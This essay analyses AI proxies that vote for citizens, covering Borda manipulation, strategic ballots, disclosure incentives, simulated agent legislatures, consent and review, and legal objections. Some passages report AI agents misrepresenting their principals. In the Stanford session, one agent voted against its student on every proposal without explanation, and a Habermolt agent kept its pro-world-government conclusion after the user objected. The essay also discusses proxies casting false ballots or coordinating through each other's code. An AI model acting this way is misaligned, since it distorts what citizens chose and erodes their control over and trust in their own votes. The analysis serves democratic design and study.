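A town could reduce persistent losses by dividing influence over the whole list of measures the way equal shares divides a budget. Winning a measure would use up some of a citizen's voting power, so people who had lost often would have more influence over the remaining measures. The smaller side would then sometimes win, which many citizens would find hard to accept on a measure they cared about. Errors would also do more harm, because a citizen whose proxy helped pass a measure she opposed would lose influence she wanted to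 use elsewhere.

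## Strategic behaviour by citizens, proposal writers and proxies

The Borda count is robust to random errors in proxies' predictions, but voters can easily manipulate it. Suppose five citizens rank options A, B and C, and each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. Three citizens prefer A to B to C, and the other two prefer B to A to C.

| Ballots of the three | Ballots of the two | A | B | C | Winner |
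|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| A, C, B | B, C, A | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |

The first row shows the true rankings. In the second, the two supporters of B falsely rank A last, so A loses two points and B wins. In the third, A's supporters do the same to B, and A wins again.

A wins again, but C, which all five citizens like least, is now only one point behind. If the proxy of one of A's three supporters swapped the first two choices on its ballot by mistake, C would beat A by six points to five. If the other four ballots were sincere, they would give C no points, so a single faulty ballot could not elect it.

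### When the calculation costs nothing

On paper ballots, the two supporters of B would struggle to do this. They would lack the operator's estimate of everyone's preferences, and they would have to act together, since A and B tie at seven points if only one of them ranks A last. Proxies also make coordination easier, because two that run on the same model with the same information may well produce the same false ballot without communicating. Finding such a ballot is simple under Borda, since software can put the preferred option first and the strongest rivals last without trying every possible ranking.

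Some voting rules are harder to exploit than others. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to find false ballots that would get a voter a better result under eight voting methods. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, and the networks had only limited information about the other votes. Under these conditions, Borda was highly manipulable, but instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, was not. A manipulator with full information, however, could gain quite a lot by exploiting instant runoff. A designer who chooses Borda because it tolerates bad predictions therefore has more reason to worry about strategy, and instant runoff gives less protection if the proxies can see everyone's estimated ballots.

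There is less evidence on language models. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test with 600 small elections. In half of them, the model can get a better result by casting a false ballot. The model sees the other four voters' ballots, and a program checks every ballot it could have cast. The paper reports only baselines so far, with no results for language models. Where a false ballot would help, a random ballot succeeds 22 per cent of the time, or 13 per cent under Borda, so a model has to beat these figures to show any skill. A designer could also use the test to check whether proxies told to vote sincerely still do so when a false ballot would get a better result. Poor scores for strategy would give little reassurance, since ordinary software could find the false ballot and pass it to the proxy.

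### Should a proxy vote to win?

A proxy that can identify a more effective ballot but doesn't cast it seems to let its citizen down. It also leaves her at a disadvantage if other proxies vote strategically, as A's supporters were in the second row.

The reference vote doesn't settle whether proxies should vote tactically, because some citizens may vote tactically in it. If Ana would have ranked A last to help B, a proxy that files her true ranking departs from her vote. But few citizens have the information to vote tactically with much precision. If every proxy voted tactically for its citizen, proxies would probably cast many ballots that no citizen would have cast.

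Strategic ballots also make proxies harder to audit. If a proxy files B, C, A for a citizen whose true ranking is B, A, C, an auditor can't tell from the ballot whether the proxy misread her or ranked strategically. Publishing the ballots would also misrepresent public opinion. In the third row of the table, for example, C appears to be everyone's second choice.

A sincere default is therefore easier to defend, provided that it applies to every proxy. If citizens could choose proxies from competing companies, a company that promised more wins would draw customers away from those offering sincere proxies. The operator should also keep each proxy from seeing other citizens' ballots or estimated preferences.

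Proxies might also coordinate by reading each other's code. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes an idea from the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which players submit programs that can do this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation can become stable if each program cooperates only after recognising suitable code in the other. Proxies for B's two supporters could likewise each commit to ranking A last only if the other does. *Things Are Getting Stranger*, an update from Free Systems, a research group that studies AI and society, lists the related question of whether cryptography can force agents to deliberate privately before they vote together, so that the count combines independent judgments.

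### Does a ban only move the strategy?

A citizen can get around a ban on strategic proxies by lying to her own proxy. If B's two supporters falsely tell their proxies that they prefer C to A, the proxies will sincerely submit the ranking B, C, A, and B will win.

The interview, the proxy and the count together form one voting procedure that turns what citizens say into a winner. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers procedures that take rankings, but a more general theorem by Gibbard covers those that take any kind of input. It implies that if at least three options can win and nobody is a dictator, a citizen will sometimes have to guess what others are saying to know what to tell her proxy.

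The opposite design lets software vote strategically for everyone, so that citizens can be honest with it. *Declared-Strategy Voting* (Cranor, 1996) proposes a system in which voters state their true preferences and the software works out an effective ballot for each of them. In one version, the software predicts the result from sincere ballots, adjusts every ballot to that prediction, and repeats this until the ballots stop changing.

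When a group chooses a number by averaging, software that votes strategically for everyone can remove the incentive to lie about one's preference. *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games* (LeGrand, Roden and Cytron) gives the example of three people who want to use 25, 40 and 70 per cent of a shared resource. Their honest answers average 45, but the third person can raise the average to 55 by answering 100. If the software exaggerates for everyone, the ballots settle at 0, 20 and 100, and the average is 40. The second person then has the result they want, and the other two cannot move it closer to theirs because their ballots are already at the minimum and maximum. The paper cites a proof that no one can get a result closer to their ideal by lying to this system, as long as everyone prefers results nearer to their ideal.

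Such designs apply a general result called the *revelation principle*, which Othman and Sandholm explain in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*. If a procedure produces certain results when people respond to it strategically, another procedure can produce the same results while making honesty everyone's best policy. The proof gives each person a "strategy formulator", in effect a strategic proxy.

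Strategic proxies can make honesty a citizen's best policy whatever others do only if the citizen already has a ballot that is best whatever others do. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that, in most votes among three or more options, such a ballot doesn't always exist. Othman and Sandholm point out that manipulable voting rules therefore have no truthful equivalent. Strategic proxies could still make honesty the best policy if they correctly predicted how everyone else would behave, but citizens couldn't check whether the predictions were correct.

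Strategy would survive a ban, but it might become much harder, which the argument against a ban leaves out. *The revelation principle fails* (2020) cites work by Kephart and Conitzer, who found that the principle can break down when lying has greater drawbacks than telling the truth. Lying to a proxy can have drawbacks because the same interview may inform many votes. If a resident pretends to hate the bus lane to help the library, her proxy may also vote against the bus shelter she wanted. She also has to guess how others will vote, although a chatbot could advise her on what to say.

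Editing the finished ballot avoids the first of these drawbacks. Citizens should keep the right to edit, since they could also vote tactically on paper. The ban is still worthwhile because it stops the operator's software from voting tactically for a whole electorate. These problems don't arise in a yes/no vote under majority rule.

### How much to tell a proxy

Even citizens who never lie can choose how much to say. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this choice in a mathematical model of two people, Alice and Bob, who are planning a weekend. Each wants a point θ on a line that runs from introverted to extroverted activities. Their AI representatives start from the same default guess μ about what people want. Alice and Bob each choose how much to reveal, α, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. On average, the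 representative then reports

λ(α) × θ + (1 − λ(α)) × μ

Here λ is the weight that the representative gives to the person's true preference. It rises with α, but each further piece of information adds less. The group's decision is the average of the two reports, and each person tries to minimise

(θ − decision)² + c(α)

The first term is the squared distance between the decision and what the person wants. The second is the burden of revealing information, such as time or lost privacy, which rises faster and faster as α increases and becomes infinite at α = 1.

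In the model's *equilibrium*, neither person can do better by changing only how much they themselves reveal. Both people reveal something, only one does, or neither does, depending on their preferences and the costs. Nobody reveals everything, and the person further from the model's default reveals at least as much as the other.

The three examples in the table set the default at 0 and use the functions from Chen and colleagues' simulations (λ = α and a cost of −ln(1 − α)).

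| What Alice and Bob want | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision by representatives | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 67% | 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 81% | 0% | 1.2 | 2 |

In the first example, Alice and Bob want opposite things, and each reveals a lot to stop the other from pulling the decision their way. Their efforts cancel out, so they would have got the same decision by saying nothing. In the second, they want exactly the same thing, but neither gets it because each leaves some of the explaining to the other. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever both people reveal something, those on opposite sides of the default reveal more than those equally far from it on the same side.

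The third example is the most worrying for a proxy vote. Bob wants something close to the default, so he says nothing and gets a better result than he would in person, while Alice does all the explaining and gets a worse one. For the two of them combined, the decision is never closer to what they want than it would be in person, but the representatives can still be worthwhile if taking part in person is burdensome enough. In this example, the burden on each of them would have to exceed about 1.45, on the same scale as the losses.

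These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that Alice and Bob know each other's preferences, care about a single dimension, and can withhold information but not misstate it. The last assumption matters a great deal because averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate. Alice and Bob also can't choose which facts to reveal, whereas a real citizen could talk only about the issues where she disagrees with the model.

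An electorate would also behave very differently from two people. If the same average covered 1,000 people, each person's information would have so little effect that, with the costs in the table and preferences between −3 and 3, nobody would reveal anything, and the decision would be the model's default. Real people might still talk to their proxies, just as they vote even though one ballot rarely changes the result, but a designer shouldn't count on self-interest to motivate them. Asking everyone the same short set of questions would reduce the advantage of people like Bob.

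### A legislature of thirty agents

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how the Stanford students who had trained proxies to predict their votes later put those proxies in a simulated legislature. Each agent got 100 tokens of play money and voted on the three shareholder proposals that had most divided the class. The agents could make public statements and offer each other tokens for votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced the promised vote, whatever the agent later tried to do. Students could watch their agents' reasoning but couldn't edit, redirect or veto anything.

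One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two proposals. The student finished with the most tokens in the class and said the trade matched his preferences better than any other part of the session. An ordinary fidelity test could count the sold vote as an error, even though he approved of it.

Other agents represented their students less well. One voted against its student's preferences on every proposal, made no deals and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides without explanation on the proposal its student cared about most. She suspected that she had trained it on what she believed but not on how strongly she believed it.

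Many agents paid others that were already voting their way. Such a payment can be useful, because a binding deal stops a rival from buying the same vote later. But the students and instructors saw no sign that the agents were reasoning this way.

A single run can show that these things are possible, but not how common they are or what caused them. In the earlier test, the agents had matched their students on only 62 per cent of votes. If every agent had an independent 38 per cent chance of getting each of the three votes wrong, about one in 18 would get all three wrong, and a class of 30 would contain at least one such agent about 82 per cent of the time. The worst agent may therefore have just predicted badly, without any strategic failure. The best trader may also have been lucky, as the article acknowledges.

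The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully. The authors don't know which features of the session mattered most, and suggest twenty more runs with deliberate changes to the rules. There is little case for letting proxies trade binding votes until someone has run experiments like these, and most democracies already forbid people to sell their votes.

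### Better models and worse bargains

Vote trading would also favour citizens with better proxies. In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, both developed by Anthropic. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

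The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

The participants were volunteers trading household goods, so the figures don't carry over to politics. But if proxies could bargain over votes, a citizen with a weak model might do badly without finding out. In a sincere vote, a better model can also represent its citizen more accurately, but it can't use that advantage to win concessions from other people's proxies. If proxies are ever allowed to bargain, they should all run on the same model.

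### One person, one proxy

All these rules assume that each proxy belongs to a different person. In the Borda example, adding one fake proxy with the ballot B, C, A makes B win by nine points to eight, even if all five real ballots are sincere. The counting rule can't prevent this because it treats every ballot equally.

In the Stanford class, the list of enrolled students solved the problem of fake participants. A town has to check identities itself, and it can't do so by judging whether an interview sounds human, because a language model could easily invent a thousand residents with detailed and consistent opinions. The town also shouldn't reject proxies just because they resemble each other. On Habermolt, many agents began their opinions with the same phrase, so two neighbours with similar views could easily have proxies that look like copies.

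The safer approach is to issue one voting credential to each person on the electoral roll, after an identity check, and to accept one ballot per credential. A citizen who tries several proxy services would then have to choose which one may vote for her. The town should keep identity checks separate from ballots, so that officials can confirm who is entitled to vote without learning how anyone's proxy voted.

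A credential shows that a proxy belongs to a real person, but not that this person controls it. A relative could answer the interview questions for a whole household, or an employer could offer to set up proxies for the staff. Asking citizens to confirm their preferences in private would help, though someone under pressure at home might have no chance to do so.

### A few providers

Even when every citizen has exactly one proxy, the proxies may depend on only two or three companies. Shareholder voting shows how this can happen. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* reports that two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, control over 90 per cent of the market for voting advice. Research suggests that an ISS recommendation might move a vote by 20 percentage points. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing such advisers with its own AI system for votes on $7 trillion of clients' assets. Andrew Hall,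 who built a replica of ISS, imagines a future in which three AI systems cast 80 per cent of such votes, and companies and activists study those systems instead of trying to persuade shareholders.

A company that provides AI proxies can change the result of a vote without intending to. Suppose it supplies 30 per cent of a town's proxies, and a model update switches 5 per cent of their ballots from B to A. A's share of the total rises by 1.5 points, and its margin over B by three. The company may never know that it has affected the vote, unlike an organiser who reruns a vote and chooses among the results.

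The company that provides the proxies may also have an interest in the result. If the measure is about a new data centre or a tax on software, the company's model would be casting votes on the company's own business. The town should send such measures to the citizens directly. It should also forbid providers from using what they know about citizens for anything except casting their ballots, since a company that knows the preferences of half the town could sell a campaign very precise advice.

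Proposal writers can also word a text to sway the proxies that read it. A neutral office should therefore write the ballot text, and the citizens in the audit sample should vote on that same text.

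## Keeping the vote the citizen's own: consent, review and withdrawal

A designer has to establish a proxy's fidelity and its authority separately. Even a proxy with perfect fidelity has no authority to vote for Ana until she gives it permission, just as a brother who could predict her every vote has no right to fill in her ballot. She could also give permission to a proxy that often misjudges her, as people sometimes give power of attorney to an unreliable relative.

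Low and Duys, two of Habermolt's developers, accept in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that an agent doesn't gain the authority to act for a person just by predicting her preferences.

Any system that asks citizens for permission has to decide how to treat those who never reply. When the fund manager Vanguard let small investors choose a voting policy for their shares, only 2 per cent of those eligible opted in, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. With the same uptake, a town of 100,000 would have 2,000 proxies, probably for people who already follow local politics. The town could instead give everyone a proxy unless they object, but that would treat silence as permission. Opting in is easier to defend for a binding vote, even though it misses many of the people proxies are supposed to reach.

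### Conditions for authorising a proxy

Citizens can also give an agent partial permission. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent and letting them decide how much freedom it has and when to step in. The proposal for AI shareholder representatives adds notices that explain each vote and a way for investors to correct their representative. A binding public vote would need at least the conditions in this table, and secrecy or privacy limits each of them.

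| Condition | What Ana can do | How secrecy or privacy limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent by issue | Let her proxy vote on parking but not on schools | Her list of permissions shows what matters to her |
| Notice | See the planned ballot in time to change it | Anyone who reads her messages learns how she will vote |
| Reasons | See what in her profile led to the vote | The explanation repeats private information |
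| Correction | Change a wrong line in her profile | A log of changes records how her opinions have moved |
| Override | Cast the ballot herself | A relative or employer can stand over her |
| Withdrawal | Cancel her permission and delete her profile | Nobody can find her ballot once it is anonymous |

The permission should also have an end date, and it should lapse if the operator replaces the model. Ana agreed to let a particular specification vote for her, and a new model may vote differently based on the same profile.

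The notices in the shareholder proposal tell investors how their representative has voted. Ana needs notice before the count, because nobody can withdraw an anonymous ballot afterwards. But notices use up the attention that proxies are supposed to save. Checking 100 planned votes at a minute each would take her an hour and forty minutes. The proxy could instead send her the full list and ask her to check only the votes it is least sure of, plus a few chosen at random, since it can be confident and wrong. She should answer the random ones before she sees what the proxy has planned, as in the audit of the count.

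An agent's reasons are useful only if they explain its vote. In the study by Su and colleagues, GPT-5 quoted people's interviews to justify its predictions, yet it was barely more accurate when the interview contained relevant evidence. Ana can run a better test by changing one line of her profile and seeing whether the planned vote changes. If everything else stays fixed, including the random seed, any difference comes from her edit.

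### How a profile can expose a secret ballot

A proxy's ballot is harder to keep secret than a paper one. Nothing connects a paper ballot to the voter once it is in the box, but anyone who has a citizen's profile can predict her proxy's ballot. If the operator publishes the specification and the random seed to show that it hasn't rerun the vote, anyone with Ana's profile and a copy of the model can reproduce her ballot exactly, even if her name has been removed from it, so the town has to protect the profiles as carefully as the ballots.

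If Ana can override her proxy without leaving a trace, her vote has some protection from being discovered, because someone who reproduces the proxy's ballot can't be sure it was the one that counted. An override can also protect her from pressure. Estonia lets online voters vote again and counts only the last vote, so a voter can obey someone standing over her and change her vote later. The same rule would work for proxies if the system gave Ana nothing she could use to prove her final vote to others.

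In response to worries about privacy, Lavi argues that armies and banks already protect very sensitive systems, and that people now share their political views freely online. Lavi adds that anonymity may become unnecessary once power is widely distributed.

These replies are weak. A bank can trace and reverse a fraudulent payment because it knows who made it, but a secret ballot must not be traceable to the voter. Posting one opinion online is also very different from revealing every vote. And secrecy protects voters from governments, but also from employers, landlords and spouses, who would still have power over them in Lavi's ideal democracy.

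Withdrawal has to work in two stages. Until the ballots become anonymous, Ana can cancel both her permission and her ballot. After that, she can delete her profile and prevent future votes, but she cannot withdraw the ballot already cast. European Union data protection law gives political opinions special protection and requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. The operator should therefore explain this cut-off before she signs up.

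### How Habermolt's agents work

Habermolt offers most of these controls, so it is a useful test of whether people use them. Low and colleagues publish the instructions its agents follow. In the interview, the agent keeps the conversation casual, asks one question at a time and saves whatever the user reveals about their values. When the agent writes an opinion, it must state a position in the first sentence and avoid presenting both sides. If the user's profile gives no clear signal, the agent should say that it has no clear position.

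The agent then ranks the candidate statements by how well they fit the user's values, whether they address the question, and whether they take a clear position. The designers instruct it to rank vague statements low, a preference some users may not share. If a user would gladly accept a vague compromise, the agent still ranks it low on their ballot. Users can avoid this by connecting their own agent with a different model and instructions.

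The researchers compared the wording of opinions within each discussion, using a similarity score on which 1 is the maximum.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions written without the user were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied, so the similarity probably isn't specific to Habermolt's own model. Opinions based on longer profiles were slightly more similar to the rest (a correlation of 0.15).

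The interviews seem to have brought out real differences between people, but 33 opinions are too few to be sure. Users also chose whether to be interviewed, and those who took part may already have had more unusual views. The score measures only how similar the texts are, and nobody asked users whether the texts matched their views.

### Agreeable statements and useful ones

A group statement can be easy to agree with because it commits nobody to anything. Low and Duys compare Habermolt's process to a popularity contest, in which bland statements win because nobody objects to them.

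Low and colleagues tested this by comparing ten ways of producing a statement in ten discussions. Two AI judges scored each statement on how well it represented the participants and how directly a government could act on it. To score representativeness, the judge read each agent's profile and opinion, then chose between the statement and one a model had written from a single plain request. Actionability scores ranged from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. These are four of the ten methods.

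| Method | Preferred to the plain request: GPT judge | Claude judge | Actionability: GPT judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's Schulze winner | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One request for a specific statement | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One plain request | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Agents rank 15 statements written by a model | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The researchers conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off. Habermolt's winner was the most representative, and the specific statement was the most actionable. But the size of the trade-off differs between the two judges' scores. Asking for a specific statement lowered the GPT judge's representativeness score by 36 points. It lowered the Claude judge's by only six points and nearly doubled its actionability score.

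With only ten discussions and no human judges, it isn't clear which is closer to the truth. A designer would need to show the statements to the participants. The problem matters less in a vote on measures already drafted, because proxies can't make the text vaguer to win support.

### Few users came back

Only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a Habermolt-hosted agent ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with theirs, but Low and colleagues can't tell them from users who neglected to review their opinions. Suppose proxies misread 100 people out of 1,000, and a similar share of all 1,000, 9 per cent, check their ballots and correct any errors. That would fix about nine of the 100 errors, so fidelity would rise only from 90 to 90.9 per cent.

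In 12 exchanges, users told their agent what was wrong with something it had written. Some said it had overstated their view, for example by calling AI "essential" infrastructure when they would have said "supporting". Others wanted it to mention a second consideration or write more simply. Nine exchanges ended with a saved revision, and in two of those the user had added whole sentences by hand.

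The other three users gave up. One had objected that central planning failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the historical point in its rewrite but still concluded in favour of a world government. An agent can't partly correct a yes/no vote in this way, but if it misreads an objection as it did here, it could still cast the wrong vote.

Correcting a profile also doesn't change what the agent has already said. If Ana's agent has misrepresented her in twenty discussions, she has to find and correct each opinion herself, and the more active the agent is, the more work this takes. A proxy system could instead record which lines of the profile affected each vote. When Ana changed a line, the system could show her every vote it had affected that she could still correct.

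Low and Duys think people rarely check on their agents because the discussions have no consequences. People might well be more careful about a binding vote, but many already ignore binding votes. Reminders seem to help, since about half of the complaints to agents followed an email that pointed users to a doubtful action. A town could also count a proxy's ballot on an important measure only if the citizen confirms it. This would lower turnout, but citizens would have approved every proxy ballot counted on those measures.

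### Where software already advises on votes

Shareholder voting is the most advanced commercial case. JPMorgan's asset-management business announced in January 2026 that it would replace outside advisers with its own AI tool, Proxy IQ, for votes at American companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the firm would "rely solely" on the tool. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower role, in which Proxy IQ manages the voting process, analyses data on more than 3,000 company meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026) also describes managers using the tool's data to guide their votes.

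The human managers therefore appear to make the final decision, although they may accept most recommendations. The evidence doesn't show how often they overrule the tool or how good its recommendations are. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the switch would be complete in the first quarter of 2026.

Proxy IQ also differs from the citizens' proxies discussed so far, because it helps the firm decide how to vote and doesn't predict how each client would vote. An American investment adviser has to vote in its clients' best interest, as Daly (2026) explains in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, so it acts more like a trustee than a delegate.

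*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes AI representatives that would predict the vote of each investor in a fund. Each vote would count in proportion to the money the investor had put in. If investors with 60 per cent of the money supported a measure, the fund could cast either 60 per cent of its shares in favour or all of them. The paper leaves open which it should do, and who would be legally responsible if a representative misread its investor. It calls for trials with real funds.

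Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on blockchains, are another early setting. Their members vote on proposals such as how to spend shared funds, and software can carry out the result automatically. The NEAR Foundation, which supports a blockchain of the same name, has been working on AI delegates for such votes. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that vote for members and ask them when unsure. Neither the NEAR project, which is still in development, nor Buterin's proposal is evidence that such agents represent people well. Notice to members also matters more in a DAO, because software may pay out the money before a member discovers that her agent misread what she wanted.

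Habermolt is closer to a proxy vote than any of these, since its agents rank options on behalf of specific people who may be absent, but its results are not binding.

### Who may cast a ballot by law

The law generally rules out AI proxies in public elections. Germany's Federal Electoral Act requires citizens to vote personally and forbids a representative to vote in their place. Someone may help a voter who can't read or has a disability, but only to carry out a choice that the voter has made and expressed, so predicting the voter's choice goes well beyond the help allowed.

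British and French law allow proxies, but a proxy must be another person with the right to vote. In Great Britain, one person can act as proxy for at most four others, and in France for at most two. These limits stop anyone from collecting large numbers of votes. Even if the law let software act as a proxy, a company that ran proxies for half a town would defeat the purpose of the limits.

Constitutional rules may be a further obstacle. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting machines used in the 2005 federal election, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. A language model that turns interviews into ballots would have great difficulty meeting this standard.

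These rules cover public elections. Clubs, housing cooperatives and towns holding advisory votes may have more freedom. The simplest lawful arrangement is for the proxy to prepare a ballot and the citizen to cast it. The software is then only an adviser, although a citizen who approves every ballot without reading it has in practice delegated her vote.

### The case for proxies

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue in their AI Frontiers essay that proxies could make democracy more equal. Poorer and less motivated people tend to vote less, and giving everyone a proxy could narrow the gap in turnout. Proxies could also make ballot questions more flexible by comparing many versions of a proposal in one vote. At present, a popular idea can fail because the proposal is badly worded, and its supporters may wait years for another chance.

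Hidalgo's case for digital twins starts from citizens' lack of time and attention. Like Sanders and Schneier, he compares proxies with democracy as it is, which is fair, since few citizens now have any say on most measures. But giving everyone a proxy doesn't give them equal influence if the proxies are less accurate for some groups, as the models in the Brazilian experiment were. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that their case depends on many assumptions about trust, and they worry that citizens could lose their own convictions by listening to an AI's version of them.

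### Is voting an act of judgement?

One objection is that a vote is a judgement the voter takes responsibility for, as well as information about her. When Ana votes on a bus lane, she weighs her own convenience against other people's and takes some responsibility for the result. If she has never thought about the bus lane, she has made no judgement, and her proxy can only predict what she might have decided. A measure could then become law without any citizen having considered it.

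Defenders of proxies can reply that people often vote without much thought, and that representatives already decide most questions for them, though representatives are supposed to consider the measure themselves and voters can remove them. The town could answer the objection better by making sure that some citizens always judge the measure themselves. The random sample that audits the proxies' count would already require several hundred people to vote for themselves, and the town could give them time to study the measure first. This would preserve human judgement in the vote as a whole, but not in everyone else's ballots.

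### Does delegation weaken citizens?

Another objection is about how taking part in politics changes people. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes between *aggregation*, which turns preferences into decisions, and *formation*, which turns people into capable citizens. In ancient Athens, the Assembly met about forty times a year, and a council of 500 citizens chosen by lot set its agenda. A few professional administrators could have decided faster, but citizens learned how to govern by taking part. Alexis de Tocqueville defended juries on similar grounds in the nineteenth century. He thought they were slower than judges and made more legal errors, but taught people to take responsibility.

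On this view, Ana would lose something even if her proxy were perfectly accurate, because she would get the right result without the practice of reaching it herself. Cosmos Institute argues that no AI system can supply this practice, because it means sharing responsibility with fellow citizens for what happens next. AI can still make it easier for people to take part, for example by explaining a planning document to the residents it affects.

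The objection is weaker where citizens have little such practice to lose. A person who has never attended a budget meeting loses no civic skill when a proxy votes on the budget for her. Cosmos Institute itself complains that modern democracies do little to form citizens, and only about a tenth of the people under Athenian rule had political rights. Low and Duys say they want to represent people in decisions that cost has kept them out of, without replacing anyone who already takes part.

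The danger is that proxies would spread beyond those decisions and replace the meetings and votes that people do attend. A designer can test for this by offering proxies to a random half of a group of volunteers and comparing the two halves a year later. If the half offered proxies attends fewer meetings or knows less about local issues, delegation has weakened their involvement.

Making public votes hard to organise may also have a benefit. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, warns that AI could draft popular initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters so easily that such votes become frequent and lose much of the debate that makes them legitimate. Altman writes about human voters, but proxies would remove one more source of delay, the need to get people to the polls. A minimum period of public discussion before every proxy vote would restore some of that delay.

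### Do language models belong in formal decisions?

Lazar and Manuali judge proposals for AI representatives by six democratic values: equal standing, control over those in power, participation, peaceful compromise, the chance to change one another's minds, and the use of everyone's knowledge. They think AI representatives are a bad idea and want to keep language models out of formal decisions, though they accept that agents might represent people more faithfully than politicians do and that the experiment is worth running.

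One of their reasons is that the losers need grounds to accept defeat. After a majority vote, they can see how the ballots produced the result. When a language model drafts the outcome, nobody can retrace how it got there. Lazar and Manuali extend this criticism to proxies, but it applies less well to them because anyone can add up proxies' ballots under majority rule. The step that is hard to trace comes earlier, when the model turns each profile into a ballot. The criticism would largely stand if most ballots went unread, as on Habermolt, but if every citizen confirmed her own ballot, the losers would have about as much reason to accept the result as they have now.

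Lazar and Manuali also object that proxies treat preferences as fixed. Regular interviews would let a proxy follow changes of mind, but Ana would still miss the experience of being persuaded by a neighbour who disagrees with her. They value that experience in itself, and think it makes compromise easier. They also doubt that agents would preserve the variety of human thinking, and the similar opinions on Habermolt give that doubt some support. Public argument also brings out facts and new proposals that nobody's profile contains. A town can partly meet this objection by holding public meetings and then updating the profiles before the vote, but only for people who attend.

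These objections are most serious when proxies vote on contested, binding measures without confirmation. They are much weaker when a proxy prepares a ballot for its citizen to approve, or when the vote is advisory. Lazar and Manuali themselves want language models to help people find and understand political information, and a proxy that showed Ana the arguments before asking for her decision would do much the same.

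### What the public might accept

Willingness to take an AI's advice is some guide to public attitudes, but people may accept advice and still refuse to delegate. Erikson's figures on British voters and chatbots are about advice. The 2 per cent uptake at Vanguard is about delegation, but to a fixed voting policy, and may reflect indifference to shareholder votes more than distrust. Habermolt's users signed up for an experiment and had little at stake.

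Researchers designing a survey for a real proxy vote should therefore ask separately about an AI that explains the measures, one that fills in a ballot for approval, and one that votes without asking. They should also state the error rate, since people may accept a proxy in principle but refuse one that gets one vote in ten wrong. The most informative answers would come from people who had just lost a trial vote, because their acceptance matters most when a result is binding.
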